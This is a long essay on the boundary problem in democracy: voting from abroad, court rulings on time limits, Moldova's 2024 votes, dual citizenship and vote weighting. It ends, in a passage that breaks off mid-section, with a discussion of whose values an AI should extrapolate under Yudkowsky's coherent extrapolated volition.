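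Owen also questions rules that treat some emigrants better than others, such as a cut-off after ten years abroad. He would accept a cut-off if a country uses it to specify who still has a stake. But if the country acknowledges that emigrants on both sides of the cut-off have a stake, he thinks it needs a compelling reason to give only some of them the vote.

### Time limits in court

In 2007 Bauböck listed several countries with time limits on voting from abroad. New Zealanders lost the vote after three years abroad, Canadians after five, Australians after six and Britons after fifteen. Two of these limits led to important judgments, with opposite outcomes.

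Harry Shindler, a British veteran of the Second World War, retired to Italy in 1982. He could not vote in the 2010 general election because of the fifteen-year limit on voting from abroad. He argued that he had kept close ties to Britain and took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled against him unanimously in *Shindler v United Kingdom* (2013). The judges accepted that a state may reserve parliamentary elections for citizens who have a close connection with it and whom its laws affect most directly. They reasoned that people living abroad are usually less concerned with a country's everyday problems and know less about them. They also considered fifteen years a substantial period and noted that anyone who moved back would regain the vote.

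Shindler's own ties did not help him, because the judges thought a state could use a general rule. Assessing each applicant's ties to Britain would burden officials heavily and might lead them to treat similar people differently. The judges also noted a clear trend in Europe towards letting emigrants vote, but did not think it had gone far enough to limit Britain's discretion.

*Frank v Canada* (2019) concerned two Canadians, Gillian Frank and Jamie Duong, who had gone to the United States to study and stayed there for academic jobs. Both said they would return if they found suitable work in Canada. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms gives every citizen the right to vote and does not mention residence, so the government admitted that the five-year limit infringed it. The government still argued that the limit was justified because it was fair to residents, who have to live with the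 laws.

The Supreme Court of Canada rejected this by five votes to two. The majority found no evidence that votes from abroad had harmed residents, and it did not think the number of years someone had been away measured their commitment to Canada. Many emigrants visit their families, follow the news online and intend to return, and they remain subject to some Canadian laws. The two dissenting judges thought parliament could reasonably require a fairly current relationship between voters and the communities in which their votes count.

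The European court in Strasbourg was asking whether Britain had exceeded the wide discretion that a human rights treaty leaves to more than forty countries, while the Canadian court in Ottawa was applying a constitution that promises the vote to every citizen. Because the courts were answering different questions, the cases do not show that five years is too short and fifteen is long enough. They do show that time limits, like other proxies in citizenship law, are easy to apply but give little information about the individual.

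Both countries have since abolished their limits. The Canadian parliament did so in December 2018, a few weeks before the judgment. The British parliament followed with the Elections Act 2022, which took effect in January 2024 and made about three million Britons abroad eligible. The British government argued that the fifteen-year cutoff was arbitrary, and that many emigrants keep deep ties to Britain through family, work or a pension and can easily stay in touch. Shindler died in February 2023, aged 101, before the act took effect.

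The fifteen-year limit had also kept Shindler, a Briton in Italy, from voting in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Valentini, an Italian in Britain, could not vote in it either, though the referendum threatened the arrangements both lived under. The stakeholder principle could support both complaints, but on Owen's view Shindler's was stronger, because the referendum was about to change what his citizenship entitled him to.

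### Past residence and renewed registration

Britain and Canada both still require voters abroad to have lived in the country at some time, which is very close to what Bauböck recommends. A past address is also easier to check than an intention to return. Britain, however, sets no minimum period of residence, so a woman who left Leeds as a baby can vote at sixty, while her younger sister, born in Sydney, cannot.

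Germany has stricter rules. Its citizens abroad can vote if they lived in Germany for at least three months after turning fourteen and within the past 25 years. Others qualify if they have become personally familiar with German politics and are affected by it. A citizen who has always lived in Strasbourg but works across the Rhine in Kehl might qualify this way. This second rule tests for a stake more directly than most electoral laws do. It also requires an official to judge whether a person is affected enough, the burden that the judges in *Shindler* wanted to spare Britain.

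Sweden's rules for voters abroad combine past residence with renewed registration. Swedes who move abroad stay on the electoral roll for ten years. To stay on it after that, they have to notify the tax agency, and each notice is valid for another ten years. They can vote in national and European elections but not in municipal ones.

Bauböck is generally wary of using obstacles to find out who cares. If voters have to travel to a distant embassy, those who turn up are likely to be richer, better educated or more partisan than other emigrants, but these traits don't give them a greater stake. Having to complete a form every ten years is a much smaller obstacle. It removes people who have lost interest without testing anyone's loyalty, and someone who misses the deadline can register again. Completing the form doesn't prove that a person has a stake, but the requirement of past residence already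 provides some evidence of one.

### Swamping and tipping

None of these rules addresses worries about the number of votes cast from abroad. Bauböck distinguishes two fears that people often confuse. *Swamping* means that votes from abroad dominate the domestic vote or make up a disproportionately large share of the total. *Tipping* means that they change the result of a close election, even if they are few.

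The more serious problem is that emigrants' votes could swamp those of residents. A small country such as Belize could have as many citizens abroad as at home, and a government that answered mainly to emigrants would no longer give residents control over the laws they live under. Bauböck thinks such a country may deny permanent emigrants the vote. Men's fear that women's votes would swamp theirs did not justify excluding women, who lived under the same laws and had a right to be included whatever the consequences. Emigrants have a weaker claim, so he thinks residents' claim to govern themselves can override it.

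The 2006 presidential election in Cape Verde is an example of tipping. Pedro Pires received 24 votes fewer than Carlos Veiga within the country but won because 65 per cent of the voters abroad, who cast only about 6.5 per cent of all votes, supported him. Bauböck does not see this as a reason to exclude them, because any group can make the difference in a close election. Pires might also have lost without the votes of women or of people under thirty.

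This is a good answer to someone who accepts that emigrants should vote and only dislikes the result. It will not persuade López-Guerra, who would say that young people in Cape Verde, unlike emigrants in Boston, have to live under the president they choose.

Reserved seats are one remedy for swamping. Emigrants elect their own members of parliament, and the legislature can give them fewer seats than their numbers would justify. In the Italian election of 2006, 2.7 million eligible voters abroad elected twelve deputies, or one for every 225,000. The roughly 47 million eligible voters at home elected the other 618, or one for every 76,000. The gap was smaller among people who voted, because turnout abroad was only 42 per cent. There was one deputy for about every 95,000 ballots cast abroad and every 64,000 cast at home.

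Bauböck would normally count emigrants' votes together with everyone else's. He argues that any claim they have to vote rests on their shared interest in the country's future, and that they can pursue special interests, such as better consulates, through associations and advisory councils. Peter Spiro is more favourable to separate seats where emigrants' interests differ from those of residents. Separate seats also make it easier to see when emigrants' votes decide an outcome, because the representatives they elected can be identified. In Italy's 2006 election, emigrants elected five senators from Romano Prodi's coalition, and his Senate majority depended on them.

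Hungary weakens the external vote in another way, and it seems to burden the wrong voters. From 2014, citizens with no address in Hungary, many of them ethnic Hungarians in Romania and Serbia who had never lived there, could vote by post and could choose a party list but not a constituency candidate. Recent emigrants who had kept a Hungarian address had a more obvious stake and could cast both votes, but they had to travel to a consulate or go home to do so.

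### Moldova in 2024

Citizens abroad changed the results of two votes in Moldova in 2024. On 20 October voters decided whether to write the goal of joining the European Union into the constitution. On 3 November President Maia Sandu, who supported membership, faced Alexandr Stoianoglo in the presidential runoff.

The referendum passed by 10,564 votes, with 749,719 for and 739,155 against, according to the electoral commission's final totals in CE Report's *Moldovan electoral body declares valid republican constitutional referendum from 20 October*. Only preliminary figures are available here for votes cast abroad. Moldova Live (2024) reported more than 240,000 of them, and L'Unione Sarda's *Moldova, pro-EU referendum wins with 50.3% of votes* put the share in favour at 77 per cent. Subtracting these votes from the official totals gives an estimate of support among voters at home. The estimate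 agrees with the partial count in Ukrainska Pravda's *Moldova chooses EU membership in referendum, 100% of votes now counted* (2024), which showed just over 45 per cent in favour when mostly domestic polling stations had reported.

*Sandu Wins, Constitutional Referendum Passes in Moldova* (Pieńkowski, 2024) gives rounded percentages for the presidential vote and a total of 1.699 million votes, a fifth of them from abroad.

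| | At home | Abroad | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum, votes | about 1,249,000 | about 240,000 | 1,488,874 |
| For / against | 45% / 55% | 77% / 23% | 50.4% / 49.6% |
| Run-off, votes | about 1,359,000 | about 340,000 | 1,699,000 |
| Sandu / Stoianoglo | 49% / 51% | 83% / 17% | 55% / 45% |

If nobody abroad had voted, the referendum would have failed by roughly 119,000 votes and Stoianoglo would have won the presidency by about 27,000. But López-Guerra would still count the votes of temporary absentees. If they voted like everyone else abroad, about 92 per cent of the voters abroad would have to be temporary absentees for the referendum to pass, which is hard to believe. For Sandu to win, only about one in eight would have to be. She might well have won under López-Guerra's rule too, since some Moldovans work abroad for part of the year and then return. He would also include foreigners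 living in Moldova, whose votes nobody can estimate.

Under Owen's proposal, the referendum result stands because the vote amended the constitution and concerned EU membership. Membership would one day make every Moldovan an EU citizen, including a builder in Padua who now needs an Italian residence permit. Emigrants also have a fairly strong claim to vote for president, so Sandu probably wins too, unless their numbers threaten the country's self-government. They cast a fifth of the votes, which is a large share but well short of domination.

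Bauböck would let Moldova give the vote to citizens abroad who had once lived there, but not to those who never had. This rule would not have changed the presidential result, because even if the excluded voters had supported Sandu as strongly as everyone else abroad, they would have had to make up at least three-quarters of the external vote to change it. The referendum was much closer. If about 20,000 of the voters abroad, or 8 per cent, had never lived in Moldova and voted like the rest, excluding them would have changed the result from a narrow yes to a narrow no.

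The published results cannot settle whether there were that many, because they show where people voted but not whether they had ever lived in Moldova, when they left or whether they meant to return. Matching the voter lists with old population registers could supply some of this information, though officials would have to decide how to classify people who left the Soviet republic before Moldova became independent in 1991. The secrecy of the ballot would still hide how each group voted. Since much of the emigration is fairly recent, most voters abroad probably grew up in Moldova, so 8 per cent seems high, but it cannot be ruled out.

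Reserved seats would not have helped in either vote, because referendums and presidential elections have no seats to reserve. The only equivalent would be to count a ballot from Padua as half a vote, which Bauböck rejects because it breaks the rule of one person, one vote.

The Party of Socialists, which had backed Stoianoglo, called Sandu's victory illegitimate because she had lost at home. Voters abroad were divided. Radio Moldova reported that most votes from western Europe favoured the constitutional amendment, while voters in Russia and Bulgaria leaned against it. The authorities opened dozens of polling stations in Italy but only two in Russia, both in Moscow. They cited security, but a government can affect who votes by choosing where to open polling stations, even if it leaves the electoral law unchanged. The losing side seems to have better grounds for objecting to the placement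 of polling stations than to emigrants' right to vote.

### Romania's mixed rules

Romania shows that an ordinary electoral law can be far from following any principle. Volacu's *Drepturile electorale ale migranților în România* ("The electoral rights of migrants in Romania") compares the country's rules as they stood in 2019 with the three main answers to the boundary problem. Romanian citizens living abroad could vote for president and parliament but not in local or county elections. Citizens of other European Union countries living in Romania could vote locally but not nationally, and other foreigners could not vote at all.

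The all-affected principle would give all these people a vote in national elections, since the result might affect any of them. It would probably give emigrants a vote in local elections too, because a mayor's decisions can affect a house they own or the parents they left behind. The all-subjected principle, as López-Guerra interprets it, would take the vote from permanent emigrants and give it to a Turkish baker who has lived in Bucharest for fifteen years. Romania currently lets the emigrants vote and excludes the baker.

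The stakeholder principle seems to fit better. Volacu takes his account of it from a 2017 article by Jean-Thomas Arrighi and Bauböck, who hold that citizens should vote in national elections wherever they live, and residents should vote in local elections whatever their nationality. On that reading, Romania's only fault is that it excludes residents from outside the European Union from local elections.

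But Volacu argues that Arrighi and Bauböck misapply their own principle. Romania is a unitary state, and parliament rather than the city council makes most of the laws that determine the baker's autonomy and well-being. If these are the test, he should have a national vote too. Owen raised the same difficulty about foreign residents.

Romania also departs from the stakeholder principle in a way that Volacu does not discuss. It has offered citizenship to most of the population of Moldova because their ancestors were Romanian citizens before the Second World War. A teacher in Chișinău who accepts can help elect Romania's president without ever having lived there, although the baker cannot vote for the mayor of Bucharest. Bauböck's rule of past residence would exclude the teacher unless she moved to Romania.

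Volacu allows that the principles, rather than Romania, might be at fault. He reports that ten other members of the European Union had the same pattern, and that another twelve differed mainly in letting all foreign residents vote locally under certain conditions. The pattern's popularity is easy to explain without appealing to principle. European law requires the local vote for citizens of other member states, and governments have their own reasons to court emigrants, while the baker, who cannot vote, has no electoral means of pressing for that right.

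## Dual citizens, unequal stakes and equal votes

If Romania let the Turkish baker in Bucharest naturalise, he would probably want to keep his Turkish citizenship. After fifteen years his business, his children's schooling and his pension all depend on Romanian institutions. But his mother lives in Izmir, he expects to inherit her flat, and he may retire there. His life depends on both countries, though not equally, so the stakeholder principle can give him a claim to both citizenships.

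If the baker naturalised in Romania, that would be good evidence that he had ties to Bucharest, but not that he had lost his ties to Izmir. Bauböck therefore opposes taking away people's citizenship merely because they have acquired another. He also objects to never letting citizens renounce their citizenship, a practice common in Arab states and found in a number of Latin American ones. People form new ties and old ones fade, so the baker should be free to give up his Turkish citizenship if he no longer wants it.

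Under the principle, someone who has only paid for citizenship has no claim to it, and Miller's collector has no claim in countries where he was not born and has never lived. The ties the principle requires usually take years to form, so few people could have a claim to more than two or three citizenships.

### How states came to accept dual citizenship

International law used to treat multiple nationality as an evil. In 1963 members of the Council of Europe agreed on a convention to reduce it, partly because two countries might both demand military service from the same man. Its 1997 successor lets states allow dual citizenship. As Bauböck notes, treaties now generally settle conflicts over duties such as military service by giving priority to the country of permanent residence. States have also made their own arrangements. When he was writing in 2007, Turkey let men under 39 who lived abroad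 pay about 5,100 euros and serve for three weeks.

According to data from the political scientist Maarten Vink and his colleagues, about three-quarters of states in 2020 let their citizens acquire another nationality without automatically losing the first, up from well under half in 1960. These figures describe how states treat emigrants, and some of the same states still ask immigrants to renounce their old citizenship when they naturalise. China, India and Japan are among the large countries that still withdraw citizenship from adults who voluntarily become citizens elsewhere.

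Until 27 June 2024, Germany normally required applicants for citizenship from outside the European Union and Switzerland to renounce their previous citizenship, unless their country of origin would not release them. A Moroccan nurse in Cologne could therefore usually keep both citizenships, while a Turkish nurse who had lived in Germany for just as long had to choose. The new law lets both keep their old citizenship, and Germans who naturalise abroad no longer lose their German citizenship. It also reduced the normal residence requirement from eight years to five. In October 2025 parliament abolished the reform's three-year fast track but kept dual citizenship.

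About 292,000 people naturalised in Germany in 2024, a record at the time, and the number of Turks among them more than doubled. This suggests that having to give up their existing citizenship had deterred many people with a claim to German citizenship, although the shorter residence requirement probably also contributed to the increase.

Turkey offers former citizens by birth a "blue card", which lets them live, work and inherit property there but not vote. A defender of the old rule could point out that the card would protect most of the baker's practical interests. However, the baker would have no vote against a government that wanted to reduce the card's privileges. Owen makes much the same complaint on behalf of foreign residents.

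### Voting in two countries

Some people who accept dual citizenship still object to dual citizens voting twice. The baker could vote for a Romanian president in Bucharest and for a Turkish one at the consulate, while a colleague with only Romanian citizenship votes once. Crooked Timber's *One woman, two votes* (2013) proposes ranking a person's passports. The first would carry all the rights of citizenship, and the second would carry all of them except the vote. Treaties allocate military service in a similar way, but they do so to spare people a double burden.

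In *Double Voting*, Goodin and Tanasoca (2014) defend a more general objection, based on the principle that democratic equality requires everyone to have equal power over the world through voting. Since nobody may vote twice in the same election, they ask why dual citizens may vote in two different places, and they reject several possible excuses. One of their analogies, recounted in Futility Closet's *Ballot Measures* (2015), is a law that would let a Texan living in Pennsylvania vote in both states while a native Pennsylvanian could vote only once. We would think this unfair even if it were legal.

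The analogy is persuasive partly because Texas and Pennsylvania belong to the same country. Both states elect members of Congress and help choose the president, so the Texan would have two votes in choosing the national government, while the Pennsylvanian had one. The baker has one vote for Romania's government and one for Turkey's, so his colleague has as much say as he does over who governs Romania.

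Goodin and Tanasoca can reply that governments affect people beyond their borders, so the baker influences the foreign policy of two countries and his colleague that of only one. This is true, but if influence over the rest of the world is what matters, dual citizenship accounts for only a small part of the inequality. An American with one passport helps choose a government that can impose sanctions on much of the world, and so has more influence than someone with both Icelandic and Maltese citizenship.

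Goodin and Tanasoca mention the idealistic remedy of giving everyone a vote in every election everywhere, which they admit is "pretty visionary". This would equalise voting power, but Icelanders would no longer govern Iceland. The country has about 390,000 inhabitants in a world of more than eight billion, so they would cast roughly one vote in twenty thousand in their own elections. For Bauböck this objection is decisive, because the stakeholder principle protects a polity's capacity to govern itself as well as an individual's claim to join it.

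People who think votes should follow affected interests can still reject the argument against double voting. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby criticise Goodin and Tanasoca's way of weighting votes and propose the Independent Proportionality Criterion, which holds that the weight of someone's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects her, regardless of any votes she has elsewhere. If a Turkish pension reform would prevent the baker from retiring in Izmir, it would affect him just as much whether or not he had voted for the mayor of Bucharest.

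In *Multiple Citizenship and Collective Decision Making* (2018), Tanasoca raises a different concern about dual citizens' votes. She argues that majority decisions are coherent only if voters share a frame of reference, and that dual citizens may bring in a second one. Most Romanians might judge a proposed trade agreement by its effect on Romanian jobs, while the baker also considers its effect on his cousin's factory near Izmir. But a Romanian with one passport and a brother in Milan also has interests abroad, and voters of different religions may judge the same law by different standards. Bauböck considers diversity of interests, identities and ideas a condition that makes democracy necessary. Tanasoca's concern would carry more weight in a small country where a large part of the electorate looked to the same powerful neighbour.

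### Two votes in one decision

The European Union is a harder case because its members make some decisions together. Giovanni di Lorenzo, the editor of the German weekly *Die Zeit*, has German and Italian citizenship. On the evening of the European Parliament election in May 2014, he said on television that he had voted twice, once at the Italian consulate and once at a school in Hamburg. European law forbids voting more than once in the same European election. Prosecutors in Hamburg opened an investigation and ended it after he agreed to make a payment.

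Di Lorenzo voted from two electoral rolls, but both ballots helped elect the same parliament. Goodin and Tanasoca's objection is correct here, and the stakeholder principle gives no reason to disagree, because a German-Italian may have separate stakes in Germany and Italy but has only one citizenship of the European Union.

National elections are less clear-cut. A German-Italian in Hamburg can legally vote in both German and Italian parliamentary elections. Ministers from both countries sit in the Council of the European Union, where most laws need the support of 55 per cent of the member states representing 65 per cent of the Union's population. He counts only towards Germany's population, but he has helped to choose two of the governments represented there, while a neighbour with only German citizenship has helped to choose one.

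National votes can decide a question common to the whole Union, and a dual citizen has two such votes. Bauböck, for example, blames the failure to share responsibility for refugees in 2015 and 2016 on individual member states that, with ample support from their voters, blocked a relocation scheme. In his view, the citizens of these states imposed an arbitrary distribution of refugees on the citizens of the whole Union.

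The Union could make people with two member states' citizenships choose one country for national elections. This would remove their small extra say in European laws. But most of what their two national parliaments decide never reaches the Council, so the German-Italian would also lose any say over either German pensions or Italian inheritance tax. It would be better to give more of the Council's power to the European Parliament, where each person already votes only once. As long as governments keep this power, dual citizens of the Union will have a slightly unfair advantage, but it seems too small to justify taking away one of their national votes.

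### Ties that come in degrees

Separate elections do not resolve another difficulty. The baker and his mother each have one vote for the president of Turkey, although she depends on Turkish hospitals every week and he visits every other summer. If a stake gives people their claim to citizenship, it is not obvious why a small stake should give the same status as a large one.

Spiro objected to the genuine link because ties vary in strength while citizenship is all or nothing. In the same response to Bauböck, he uses this point to challenge equal status, arguing that some people have a genuine claim to be citizens without deserving equality. Reserved parliamentary seats for citizens abroad, which often give their votes less weight, seem to him a sensible way to recognize this. Yet he also believes citizenship would lose its essential meaning without equality, so he expects citizenship as an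 institution to decline.

Bauböck concedes that migration has made stakes unequal, but points out that democracies already handle conflicts between different kinds of equality. California has about 35 times as many people as Rhode Island, but each elects two US senators, because the Senate treats states as equals while the House of Representatives treats individuals as equals. He does not think this justifies weighting the votes of emigrants, who do not form a state within a federation. His example shows that equality can be complicated, but it does not answer Spiro's question of why the baker should count as much as his mother.

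### Power in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argue that the basic principle should be power in proportion to people's stakes in a decision, rather than equal votes. They define a stake as the difference the decision makes to someone's interests, meaning how well her life goes, not just how much money she has. Strong feelings about an issue do not by themselves give someone a stake in it.

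They think we already accept much of this. People outside a town have no vote on its bus routes because they have little or no stake in them, and shareholders vote in proportion to their shares. They interpret personal freedom similarly. Whether I go to church is up to me because the stake is almost entirely mine. They think one person, one vote is appropriate when stakes are roughly equal, and that this is a reasonable assumption about citizens in a general election.

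Suppose a district has 100 voters, 60 on the mainland and 40 on an island, and votes on whether to close the ferry. Closing it would save each mainlander 100 euros a year in taxes and cost each islander 300 euros in lost work and extra travel. For simplicity, officials measure stakes in euros, and everyone votes for the option that is better for them.

| Rule | For closing | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
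| Equal votes | 60 | 40 | The ferry closes |
| Weighted, islanders lose 300 euros each | 6,000 | 12,000 | The ferry stays |
| Weighted, islanders lose 140 euros each | 6,000 | 5,600 | The ferry closes |
| As above, islanders' losses count a tenth more | 6,000 | 6,160 | The ferry stays |

The mainlanders win if votes are equal, although the islanders lose twice as much in total as the mainlanders save. Weighting the votes would keep the ferry. Brighouse and Fleurbaey observe that abstention can sometimes have the same effect for a 40 per cent minority with high stakes. If 21 mainlanders did not care enough to vote, the islanders would win by 40 votes to 39 even with equal votes.

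Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general version of this result. Let *I*(*x*) stand for how well a voter's interests fare under option *x*, and let *f* be a function that can give more importance to improvements for people who are badly off. In a choice between *x* and *y*, the voter's weight is the size of the difference between *f*(*I*(*x*)) and *f*(*I*(*y*)). If everyone votes according to her interests, the weights of the votes for *x* add up to the total gain from choosing *x* over *y*, and the weights of the votes for *y* add up to the total loss. The winner is therefore the option with the larger sum of *f*(*I*) over all voters.

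Every option then has a place on a single numerical scale, so majority preferences cannot form a cycle. Under ordinary majority rule, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. Officials who know everyone's weight would still have to hold a vote, because a weight measures how much a person stands to gain or lose, not which option she favours.

### Who would measure the stakes

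The last two rows of the table show that the officials who set the weights would decide the issue before anyone voted. Islanders and mainlanders will disagree about how much work the island would lose, and the ferry closes if officials put the loss below 150 euros each. They will also disagree about whether a poorer person's loss should count for more, and in the last row an adjustment of a tenth reverses the result.

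Officials could also abuse this power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention that people without property once had no vote, partly because only taxpayers supposedly had a stake in politics. They reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, because knowing more does not entitle anyone to speak for other people's interests. But a government that wanted to help educated voters could argue that they have larger stakes, for example because they pay more tax. Dual citizens would be even easier to target, because a government could claim that their second passport leaves them with less to lose.

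If citizens voted on the weights instead, someone would first have to decide how much each vote in that ballot should count. This is a version of the boundary problem. Equal votes still leave open who belongs to the electorate, but they avoid the further question of how much each member's vote should count.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that their principle should serve as a guideline, and they do not claim to have a method ready for use. A guideline is attractive because governments can often respond to unequal stakes without weighting anyone's vote. The district could let an island council run the ferry within a fixed budget, or require the islanders' consent before closing the ferry. Someone must still judge who has a large stake, but the judgement concerns a public service and a known place, and officials do not have to quantify each voter's stake.

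### A threshold with equality above it

Bauböck's principle only requires judging whether someone's tie is strong enough for membership, and everyone above that threshold has the same status. In 2007 Bauböck admitted that indicators such as birth and residence sometimes misclassify people, but he preferred them to giving officials wide discretion to assess each person's interests. An official who checks whether the baker has lived in Bucharest for five years has less room for prejudice than one who must decide whether his stake is worth 0.6 or 0.7 of a vote.

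Brighouse and Fleurbaey use the same device for moral competence, a person's ability to recognise and promote her own and others' interests. They think adults differ in this ability but cannot be ranked in a publicly acceptable way, so everyone above a minimum should count equally. Age is a reasonable threshold for children because most develop at a similar rate and being too young is no disgrace, whereas a public ranking of adults would humiliate those near the bottom. They do not extend this argument to stakes, but it seems to apply. If the baker's vote counted for only seven-tenths, he and everyone at his polling station would see that Romania considered him less of a citizen than his neighbours.

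The threshold does not make his stake equal to anyone else's, and Spiro could fairly ask why a small difference in ties should decide whether someone gets a full vote or none. Bauböck uses several thresholds, which is less crude than using one. He would let an emigrant's child inherit citizenship but not vote until she had lived in the country, and he would let foreign residents vote in their city. People's rights can therefore vary with their ties, while every vote in a given election counts equally.

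Equal votes also have value beyond convenience. Owen cites an argument by the philosopher Thomas Christiano that people have a fundamental interest in being able to see that their society treats them as equals, which is hard without a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that equal votes can be disrespectful too, if people with little at stake outvote people with a great deal. The islanders would probably agree, but their complaint is about one decision, and next year they may be the ones with little at stake when the mainland votes on its sewers. Membership covers all these decisions and others nobody has thought of yet, so a permanently lower weight would put someone at a disadvantage in every one.

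This argument is convincing for people who live in the country. A dual citizen in Bucharest needs the courts and hospitals as much as his neighbours do, even if a second passport makes it easier for him to leave. A rich Romanian with only one passport might find leaving even easier, and nobody proposes to reduce her vote for that reason.

This argument is less convincing for citizens abroad. The baker will not live under most of the laws that a new Turkish parliament passes, and this would still be true next year. Half a vote might reflect his position better than a full vote or none. Bauböck can reasonably say that the inaccuracy is worth accepting to avoid creating ranks of citizens, particularly as he lets states exclude emigrants whose votes would overwhelm those of residents. But the dangers of unequal votes do not show that the baker's stake is equal to his mother's.

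Equal votes also do not remove an inequality that Spiro expects to grow. In poorer countries, people who are also citizens of a rich one have opportunities that their neighbours lack. The teacher in Chișinău who became a Romanian citizen through her grandparents can take a job in Vienna without a visa, while a colleague with only Moldovan citizenship needs a permit to work there. Bauböck's limits on descent would deny the teacher this advantage unless she or her parents had lived in Romania. They would not deny it to another colleague who spent ten years in Padua, became an Italian citizen and came home. She has a good claim to both citizenships. All three women have the same vote in Moldova, but only the colleague without a second citizenship lacks the right to move to an EU country if Moldova is badly run.

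## Whose values an AI should extrapolate

A parliament that defines citizenship badly can correct the law later, as Germany did in 2024 when it accepted dual citizenship for immigrants. Some writers on artificial intelligence worry about a choice of members that nobody could correct, which is the choice of whose wishes a hypothetical *superintelligence* (an AI far more capable than any human) should act on.

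In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and reasoned better. He called the proposal provisional and wrote that he might scrap it the following year. In a later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he reserved it for developers already confident that they can make an AI pursue a very complicated goal, and he advised against trying it with a first AI.

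### From decisions to volitions

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that although Fred decided on box A, his *volition* is for box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating a volition means working out, from facts about someone's mind, what that person would choose after improvements such as knowing more.

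Besides knowing more, people would think faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better, so someone with a clumsy plan would find the simple one. They would also be more like the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own, the extrapolation would leave out his wish to kill Steve. People would also have "grown up farther together", so the AI would have to model how they influence one another instead of modeling each person separately.

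The further the AI extrapolates, the less Fred may recognise the result as his own. Yudkowsky calls this *distance*. He uses *spread* when the extrapolation could turn out in several ways, and *muddle* when a person's wishes contradict one another.

### How disagreement counts

The AI would act only where people's extrapolated volitions agree closely enough, which is what "coherent" refers to. For example, nearly everyone might want to survive, while people still disagree about pizza toppings. On Arbital's account, the AI would then protect their lives and leave the pizza to them. Gopal Sarma (2017) adds in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that the scope for agreement depends on resources. Two people who each want an apple have no dispute if there are two apples.

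Yudkowsky wanted the AI to weigh how strong and clear a preference is, as well as how many people hold it. A mild and muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and settled one of 10 per cent. He also wanted it to be easier to prevent something than to bring it about, because a warning from our wiser selves is safer to follow than a positive instruction we cannot understand. If humanity had no coherent wishes, the AI should shut down safely and let everyone see that the attempt had failed.

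This resembles Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weighted voting, except that Yudkowsky counts how strongly people feel rather than their interests. In 2023 he added a warning, which he credits to Thomas Cederborg, about letting the extrapolated people bargain when a lottery will make one of them dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose 1 per cent of them sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. If a good outcome is worth 1 and hell is worth −100, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the others. That is worse than getting nothing, so the 1 per cent could demand almost everything in return for calling off the lottery. A base that includes everyone includes any such people, and how much harm they can do depends on the rule for combining volitions.

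### Why start with everyone alive

The *extrapolation base* is the set of people, or other beings, whose volition an AI would extrapolate. Yudkowsky proposes the billions of humans alive when the AI starts. He sees no reason why the programmers, whom he describes as ordinary people stuck with an absurd job, should have a larger vote than anyone else.

He also wants to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are clever and cautious enough to build one, and asks what advice he would give them. He would not want them to extrapolate only Muslims' values, and they would not want him to extrapolate only atheists' values. Neither side could persuade the other to accept its narrower group, so each would advise the other to include the whole world.

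When asked whether wiser and kinder people should count for more, Yudkowsky replied that somebody would have to define wisdom and kindness, and that programmers who did so would be taking over the world by proxy. He added that if the wisest people alive are not wise enough, the AI would have to extrapolate their values further anyway, so it might as well extrapolate everyone's.

The argument about fighting is strongest for people who can fight or bargain. It gives no reason to include chimpanzees or people who are not yet born, and it supports including babies only because adults care about them. The argument about fairness could cover more of these cases, but it needs an account of who is owed a fair share.

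In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that it is unclear who counts as "everyone". He asks about embryos, people with severe dementia and patients in a permanent vegetative state, and whether each half of a split brain should count separately. He also asks about the dead, future people, animals, digital minds and extraterrestrials. One option he considers is to start with the adults alive when developers create the AI, and let the extrapolation determine whether to add others. He expects the exact treatment of borderline humans to make little difference because there are relatively few of them. This reasoning doesn't apply to animals or future people, who could vastly outnumber living adults.

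### The base comes first

An AI cannot extrapolate values until somebody has given it a list of the people whose minds it should start from. It might later conclude that the list was wrong, but it would reach that conclusion by extrapolating the values of the people on it. This is the boundary problem again, with programmers in place of the officials who draw up the electoral roll.

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) argues that the designers of any AI meant to follow society's values have to decide on *standing* (whose values count), *measurement* (how to find out what those values are), and *aggregation* (how to combine them). Yudkowsky's answers are all living humans for standing, the improvements that Fred undergoes for measurement, and coherence for aggregation. Baum argues that designers cannot leave these decisions to the AI, because how they set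 it up determines how it will treat the questions.

Baum illustrates standing with self-driving cars. If a car learns how fast to drive from its passengers, they have standing, but the people who breathe its pollution do not. Children could also be left without standing. About a quarter of humanity is under fifteen, so Bostrom's option of starting with adults would exclude a large group. Young people also tend to differ from older people on some questions, such as the acceptance of gay and transgender people. Parents may look after their children's interests, but Baum thinks future generations are at greater risk because people generally care less about the distant future.

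Baum concludes that the case for following society's values is weaker than it looks, because developers who choose this approach to avoid imposing their own ethics still have to make ethical choices. Yudkowsky had already conceded this when he wrote that handing decisions to humanity is still a decision. But some choices about whose values to include are less presumptuous than others. A programmer who includes a billion strangers whose views she dislikes imposes her own values less than one who includes only her friends.

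More than one base could be endorsed by its own members on reflection, so designers may not be able to use that test to choose between bases. All living humans might endorse a base of all living humans, while the followers of one religion might, even after long reflection, endorse a base of only themselves. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions of volition could settle into different end points, each best by its own standard, and he does not mind as long as the result is a nice place to live. That condition is less reassuring if the end points differ over who belongs, because the people left out had no part in judging how nice the place is.

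### Could a narrow base widen itself?

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both reply that exclusion from the initial extrapolation base need not be permanent. If the members of that base would, on reflection, want to include chimpanzees, the AI could add them in the next round.

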